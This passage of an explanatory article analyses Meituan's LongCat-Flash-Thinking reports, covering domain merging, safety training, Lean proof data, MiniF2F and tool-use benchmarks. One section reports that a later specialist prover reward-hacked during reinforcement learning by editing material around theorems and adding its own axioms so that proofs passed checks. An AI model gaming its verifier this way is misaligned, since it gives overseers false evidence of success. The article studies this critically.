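The results give less support to its reason for separating the domains. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference between them, and mixed training reached a similar score with about 64% of the GPU-hours that separate training used. When the separate models were trained for only 200 steps each, to bring the computation closer to that of the mixed run, the mixed model scored 4.15 points higher on average. Merging itself caused some interference. Adding the mathematics model to the code model lowered the score on one version of LiveCodeBench by 4.6 points. However, mixed training sharply reduced the model's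 ability to check the steps of its own reasoning.

This doesn't refute Meituan's complaint, which concerns asynchronous training of a model 140 times as large. Other papers are also divided. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) treats cross-domain interference as a known problem but says that merging weights often gives suboptimal results. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares mixing, merging and distillation under the same set-up. It finds that combining domains doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve or measurably harm its other abilities, and recommends choosing a method based on cost and how closely the domains are related.

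Meituan's later work suggests that uneven batches, rather than conflicts between skills, may have caused much of the trouble with mixing domains. For the January 2026 model, Meituan trained on more than 20 domains of tool use within each batch, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*. It generated extra responses for slow or difficult domains so that every domain contributed a similar amount, and the training reward rose steadily. The comparison is imperfect, though, because different kinds of tool use have more in common with one another than with competition mathematics.

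### The general stage and safety

For the final general round, Meituan used open-source and synthetic prompts filtered for quality and difficulty. It says it used PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. Meituan gives no safety scores from before and after this round, so the round's effect on safety is unknown.

Most of the safety training that Meituan describes happened earlier, during SFT. Its content policy sorts prompts into more than 40 categories and allows five types of response: comply, comply with a guideline, soft refusal, soft refusal with a guideline, and hard refusal. A small model assigns each prompt to a category, and human annotators improve the responses accordingly. Meituan also adjusted the ordinary training data to discourage the model from refusing harmless requests.

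It then tested the finished model on private prompts in four areas, with accuracy as the measure:

| Area | LongCat-Flash-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | GPT-5-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 93.7 | 79.2 | 84.3 | 56.8 |
| Crime | 97.1 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Misinformation | 93.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 41.9 |
| Privacy | 98.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

LongCat-Flash-Thinking leads in every area except privacy, but the size of some gaps may be misleading. Meituan wrote both the test prompts and the content policy it trained the model on, and other developers draw the line between answering and refusing in different places. GPT-5's score of 41.9 on misinformation could reflect a different policy as much as a failure. Nobody outside Meituan can check this because the prompts are private.

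The scores also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, or how well it resists attempts to trick it into answering harmful ones. The report contains no assessment of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. This is a significant gap because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the refusals away. The January 2026 report's main results table has no safety scores.

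### What Meituan kept in later models

The January 2026 model still started from separately trained domain models. Meituan combined them through "model-level and data-level merging", without explaining the second term.

It replaced the modified GRPO objective, however, with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which calculates one importance ratio for a whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

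The numerator is the probability that the current policy gives response $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and the denominator is the same probability under the older policy. $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 10 and all the others have a ratio of 1, then $s_i = 10^{1/1000} \approx 1.002$. An outlier like this needed a special bound under the old objective, but it has little effect here.

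Meituan cites GSPO's record on MoE models and its stability on long tasks, but publishes no comparison between GSPO and the objective it replaced. The new formula has a single clipping range and no correction for the software gap. Meituan may have dropped that correction or left it out of the equation.

LongCat-2.0 may have moved away from merging weights. DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that it uses an "MOPD architecture" to combine three groups of experts, for agent tasks, reasoning and interaction. In this account, a gating network picks the most suitable group for each task when the model is in use. Meituan's model card for LongCat-2.0 doesn't confirm any of this or mention MOPD. It attributes the model's coding and agent skills partly to "dedicated post-training".

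Elsewhere, MOPD stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a training method rather than an architecture. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher for each domain. A single student then writes its own responses, and the teachers provide feedback on them. In one version, used for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the feedback on each token depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the student gives it 20%, the signal is $\ln 2 \approx +0.69$, and training makes the token more likely. The student can therefore learn even from a problem on which all its attempts fail, where GRPO would give no signal.

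If LongCat-2.0 uses this method, its three groups are probably teachers whose skills end up in one network, and the gating network in the press account is probably a misunderstanding. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process that turns twelve specialists into one deployable model. Each training sample goes to exactly one teacher, which is easy to confuse with choosing an expert when a user asks a question.

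## Formal proof, tool use and the comparison with DeepSeek and Qwen

Meituan claims that LongCat-Flash-Thinking is clearly ahead of other open models in formal proof. Little of that skill seems to come from the reinforcement learning described so far. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), Meituan's report on a later specialist model, acknowledges that the company did not work on formal reasoning during the earlier model's reinforcement learning. Most of the skill probably came from the proofs in the fine-tuning data, though practice on ordinary mathematics may have helped.

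### How Meituan built the proof data

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A very short example is:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x = 6) : x = 3 := by linarith
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if *x* is a real number and 2*x* = 6, then *x* = 3. The rest is the proof, which here is a single command that handles linear equations and inequalities. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, so a developer can check millions of attempts without a human reader or a second model.

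Verified Lean proofs are scarce, so Meituan made its own. It collected competition problems written in ordinary language, along with their answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to translate each one into a Lean statement. It then compiled each statement with a placeholder for the proof to catch syntax errors. Another model compared the statements that compiled with the original problems and removed those whose meaning had changed.

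Existing theorem-proving tools solved some of these statements. For each solution, a model wrote out a line of thought in ordinary language that could lead to the proof. Meituan fine-tuned its base model on the statements, thoughts and proofs together, which gave it a first prover. It then repeated the following loop for a fixed number of rounds:

1. The current prover attempts every statement that remains unsolved.
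2. Lean checks the attempts, and the successful proofs join the dataset.
3. A model writes the line of thought for each new proof.
4. Meituan retrains the prover from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Meituan used the final dataset in LongCat-Flash-Thinking's SFT. It does not publish the number of statements or rounds, or the share of statements that the prover eventually solved. It also reports no test of the written thoughts. A model wrote them after seeing the finished proof, so they may explain why a proof works without showing how to find one.

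The check on meaning is another possible weak point. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, had Lean experts review translations that a language model had already judged. For one translator, the model approved 97.5% of the statements and the experts only 62.7%. For a better translator the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. (These translators had up to 128 attempts per problem. With a single attempt, the model was mostly stricter than the experts.)

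Mistranslations do less harm in Meituan's loop than they would in a competition. If Lean accepts a proof of a mistranslated statement, the result is still a valid theorem and a usable example. A false statement stays unproved. The more likely harm is a bias towards easy problems, since the prover will solve accidentally simplified ones first.

### MiniF2F scores and the missing specialists

Meituan tested formal proof on MiniF2F-Test, a set of 244 statements taken from school mathematics and from competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model had to write each proof in one go, without seeing Lean's error messages. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* gives these pass@k scores, in per cent:

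| Attempts | LongCat-Flash-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | GPT-5-Thinking | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 39.7 | 20.9 |
| 32 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 51.2 | 26.6 |

LongCat-Flash-Thinking leads DeepSeek's model by 18 points (about 44 problems) with one attempt per problem, but by only 2.1 points (about 5 problems) with 32 attempts. DeepSeek's model can find nearly as many of the proofs, but LongCat-Flash-Thinking finds them much more reliably, as one would expect from fine-tuning on a large stock of verified proofs.

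Meituan lists its sampling parameters as a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 1, but the top-k value is probably a misprint. A top-k of 1 makes the model always pick the most likely token, so 32 attempts would be practically identical and the score could hardly rise from 67.6% to 81.6%.

A bigger problem is that the table contains only general-purpose models, and Meituan's claim of a lead holds only against those. Several specialist provers with open weights had already reported higher scores. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results at 32 attempts of 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 84.6% for its 8-billion-parameter version and 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B. Meituan's later report adds 84.0% for Kimina-Prover-72B. DeepSeek's open prover therefore slightly outscored LongCat-Flash-Thinking at 32 attempts, and the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2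 beat both. Among closed systems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved 243 of the 244 problems, though with an elaborate search, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

### What counted as a proof

Lean's `sorry` command stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. Meituan relied on this when it checked the syntax of its statements. For the MiniF2F test, Meituan says only that it accepted proofs that passed the Lean server's syntax check, and does not explain how it excluded proofs with placeholders. Leang and colleagues state that they reject any proof that contains `sorry` or a similar command, and that they require the original statement to appear word for word in the output.

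Meituan probably excluded placeholders without saying so. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses the same open-source Lean server and sorts results into passes, failures and proofs with placeholders. But the same report shows that excluding placeholders is not enough. About 80 steps into reinforcement learning on proofs, the specialist model's success rate jumped because the model had learned to cheat by editing the material around the theorem, for example by adding its own axioms.

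Meituan then checked the reward-hacking model's proofs on 1,024 training problems. Of these proofs, 97.9% compiled and 97.6% also kept the target theorem unchanged, but only 27.9% passed a stricter check of the whole file. After Meituan fixed the reward and resumed training, 48.7% of the new model's proofs passed the stricter check.

This doesn't imply that the 67.6% is inflated nearly as much. LongCat-Flash-Thinking had no reinforcement learning on proofs, so it had much less opportunity to learn such tricks. The data loop did apply the same pressure mildly, because it kept whatever Lean accepted and retrained on it. Rescoring the 2025 proofs with the strict checker would settle this, but Meituan has not published such a test.

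### MiniF2F after 2025

Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the benchmark's 488 Lean statements, which span the validation and test sets. They found that 16 statements, 13 of them in the test set, were unprovable as written. By that count, the highest possible score on the original test set is 94.7%, so any higher score must come from a corrected version. Meituan does not state which version it used in 2025.

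Many other statements were easier than the competition problems they were meant to represent. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the original difficulty, a Goedel-Prover-V2 model's score fell from 82.0% to 74.2% with 32 attempts, and to 72.5% on a version that also requires the model to find the answer before proving it. LongCat-Flash-Thinking would probably score lower as well, but its score on the corrected set is unknown.

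In 2026 the original test set no longer separates strong provers. Leang and colleagues call it saturated, and their 4-billion-parameter prover solves 86.1% of it with 32 attempts per problem. General models have also reached this level when they can use Lean to search for proofs. *VERITAS* (2026) reports 86.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% for GPT-6 Luna, with no additional training on Lean.

Meituan's specialist reached 97.1% with up to 72 attempts per problem, after Meituan replaced some faulty problem statements. Most of its advantage over LongCat-Flash-Thinking comes from how it builds proofs. When it writes whole proofs without feedback, it scores 84.4% at 32 attempts, only 2.8 points above the 2025 model. Lean's error messages raise that to 90.2%, and breaking each theorem into smaller lemmas raises it to 93.9%. The rest comes from the larger number of attempts and a search that keeps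 splitting difficult lemmas.

Researchers now also use PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems. The specialist solves 41.5% of them, while ByteDance reports 87.9% for Seed-Prover 1.5 with an undisclosed amount of search.

### Choosing tasks that need tools

Models can often answer the questions in existing tool-use datasets without calling a tool, so training on them teaches little about when to use one. Meituan filtered such questions out by having a baseline model attempt each query several times with tools and several times without. A judge model then calculated the two pass rates. The "tool necessity" of a query $x$ is the difference between them:

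$$v_x = s_{\text{with}}(x) - s_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Meituan kept a query only if its tool necessity $v_x$ and its pass rate with tools were high enough and its pass rate without tools was low enough. It does not publish the thresholds, so the following example uses invented ones: $v_x$ above 0.4, a pass rate above 0.5 with tools, and a pass rate below 0.3 without them.

| Query | Passes with tools | Passes without | Tool necessity | Result |
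|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.75 | Kept |
| B | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.375 | Dropped, because tools help too little |
| C | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.50 | Dropped, because it fails too often even with tools |
| D | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Dropped, because the model can often manage without tools |

The measure depends on the baseline model, which Meituan does not name. A stronger model might not need tools for query A. With only a few attempts per query, chance could also push a borderline query over a threshold.

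For the queries it kept, Meituan had a strong model write several complete solutions in an environment of real and simulated tools. A panel of judge models selected only the solutions that were correct, consistent and complete in their use of tools. Meituan then sorted these by the number of tool calls, whether one call depended on another, and how much planning the task took, to arrange training from simple to complex.

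### Fewer tokens on AIME-25

Meituan's most prominent tool-use result is on AIME-25, the 2025 edition of the competition used in the pilot. With tools, LongCat-Flash-Thinking used an average of 6,965 tokens per problem instead of 19,653, about 65% fewer, and Meituan says accuracy held steady.

The 65% reduction in tokens is relative to the same model without tools, not to DeepSeek's or Qwen's models. The token count also leaves out the time and computing power needed to run the tools. Meituan doesn't say whether the count includes the text that the tools returned.

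AIME suits this kind of saving well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can often replace pages of case-by-case reasoning. The model had also practised on mathematics problems that require tools. Since it solves about 90% of AIME-25 without tools, the test as a whole would score close to zero on Meituan's measure of tool necessity. The tools made the model's answers shorter but no more accurate, and showing a similar saving on other kinds of work would require separate evidence.

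### Customer-service tasks

τ²-Bench tests something closer to everyday work. The model acts as a customer-service agent that has to follow company rules, talk to a simulated customer and use tools to look up or change records. In the telecom tasks the customer can act as well, for example by changing settings on a phone. The scores, in per cent, are averages over four attempts:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
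|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 71.5 | 67.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 65.4 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 68.2 | 58.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5-Thinking (score from an outside report) | 81.1 | 62.6 | 96.7 |

LongCat-Flash-Thinking beats the DeepSeek and Qwen models in all three areas, and its airline score is the highest of the seven models Meituan compared. This is a stronger result than the token saving, because the model's tool-use reinforcement learning consisted of mathematics problems. The result suggests that the fine-tuning examples, the final general round, or both gave the model skills that carry over to conversation.

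The January 2026 model averages 88.2% across the three areas, against 74.0% for its predecessor. Those figures are not directly comparable. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a new customer simulator, based on GPT-4.1, and corrections to 19 faulty airline cases. Qwen's model appears in both years' tables, but comparing its scores doesn't show how much these changes affected the results, because Meituan took Qwen's newer retail and airline scores from an outside report.

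Two other results from January make a real improvement more likely. Under the new conditions, the January model scored 78.8% before reinforcement learning and 88.2% after it. On VitaBench, Meituan's own test of everyday service tasks, Qwen's score fell from 21.5% to 14.5% when marking became stricter, while LongCat's barely changed, from 29.5% to 29.3%. A nearly unchanged score under stricter marking implies that the newer LongCat model was better.

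Meituan also shows that the January model's scores on two agent benchmarks rose during a training run that used only synthetic data. This is good evidence of transfer, though some doubt remains because DORA's production training tasks may overlap with the benchmarks.

### The wider comparison with DeepSeek and Qwen

The table below gives Meituan's September 2025 scores on other tests, in per cent. Meituan measured all of them except DeepSeek's SWE-Bench score, which comes from an outside report.

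| Test | What it covers | LongCat-Flash-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| AIME-24 | Competition mathematics | 93.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| AIME-25 | Competition mathematics | 90.6 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| HMMT-25 | Competition mathematics | 83.7 | 80.4 | 83.8 |
| BeyondAIME | Harder competition mathematics | 69.5 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
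| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 81.5 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 79.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| OJBench | Harder competitive programming | 40.7 | 33.6 | 32.1 |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract visual puzzles | 50.3 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| SWE-Bench | Repairing real software | 59.4 | 66.0 | 34.4 |
| BFCL V3 | Calling functions correctly | 74.4 | 55.4 | 75.7 |

Qwen's model scores higher than LongCat-Flash-Thinking on all five mathematics tests, though never by more than 2 points. It is also smaller, with 235 billion parameters (22 billion active) to LongCat's 560 billion (27 billion active). Meituan writes that its model surpasses rivals with more active parameters. LongCat does surpass DeepSeek's model, which has more active parameters, in several areas, but the claim does not apply to Qwen's model, which has fewer.

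LongCat-Flash-Thinking has a more convincing lead in competitive programming and abstract puzzles. It also scores 56.0% on a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 1.0% for DeepSeek and 2.0% for Qwen. Gaps that wide often result from training on the specific kind of task. Meituan trained its model on logic puzzles generated by programs, but does not say whether they included Sudoku.

DeepSeek's 6.6-point lead on SWE-Bench is hard to interpret, because the software that lets a model read files and run tests can change its score considerably. Still, LongCat's January 2026 model also trailed DeepSeek's newer V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 70.0% to V3.2's 73.1%.

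Meituan left DeepSeek-R1, the January 2025 model that made DeepSeek widely known, out of its comparison. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME-24 and 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond. For R1-0528, the update released that May, it reported 91.4% and 81.0% on those benchmarks, along with 87.5% on AIME-25 and 73.3% on the same period of LiveCodeBench. LongCat-Flash-Thinking scores higher than the update on all four. However, the test conditions differ, including the sampling temperature and the number of responses averaged, so a margin like the half point on GPQA-Diamond is too small to be meaningful.

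All these scores are now out of date. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had reached 100% on AIME-25 with code tools and at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and newer models have come out since. The research literature seems to contain no independent evaluation of LongCat-Flash-Thinking, although public leaderboards may include results for it.

The three companies also trained their models differently. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning in a base model without any SFT. It then trained R1 on a few thousand example responses, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on about 800,000 samples and a final, broader round of reinforcement learning. Qwen3 began with SFT on long chains of thought and reinforcement learning on just under 4,000 problems. Alibaba then used more SFT to combine thinking and non-thinking modes in one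 model, and finished with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Meituan trained separate domain models and merged their weights, which was not part of the training for R1 or Qwen3. The DeepSeek and Qwen models in Meituan's table are later versions, with different data and base models, so their scores can't show which approach works best.
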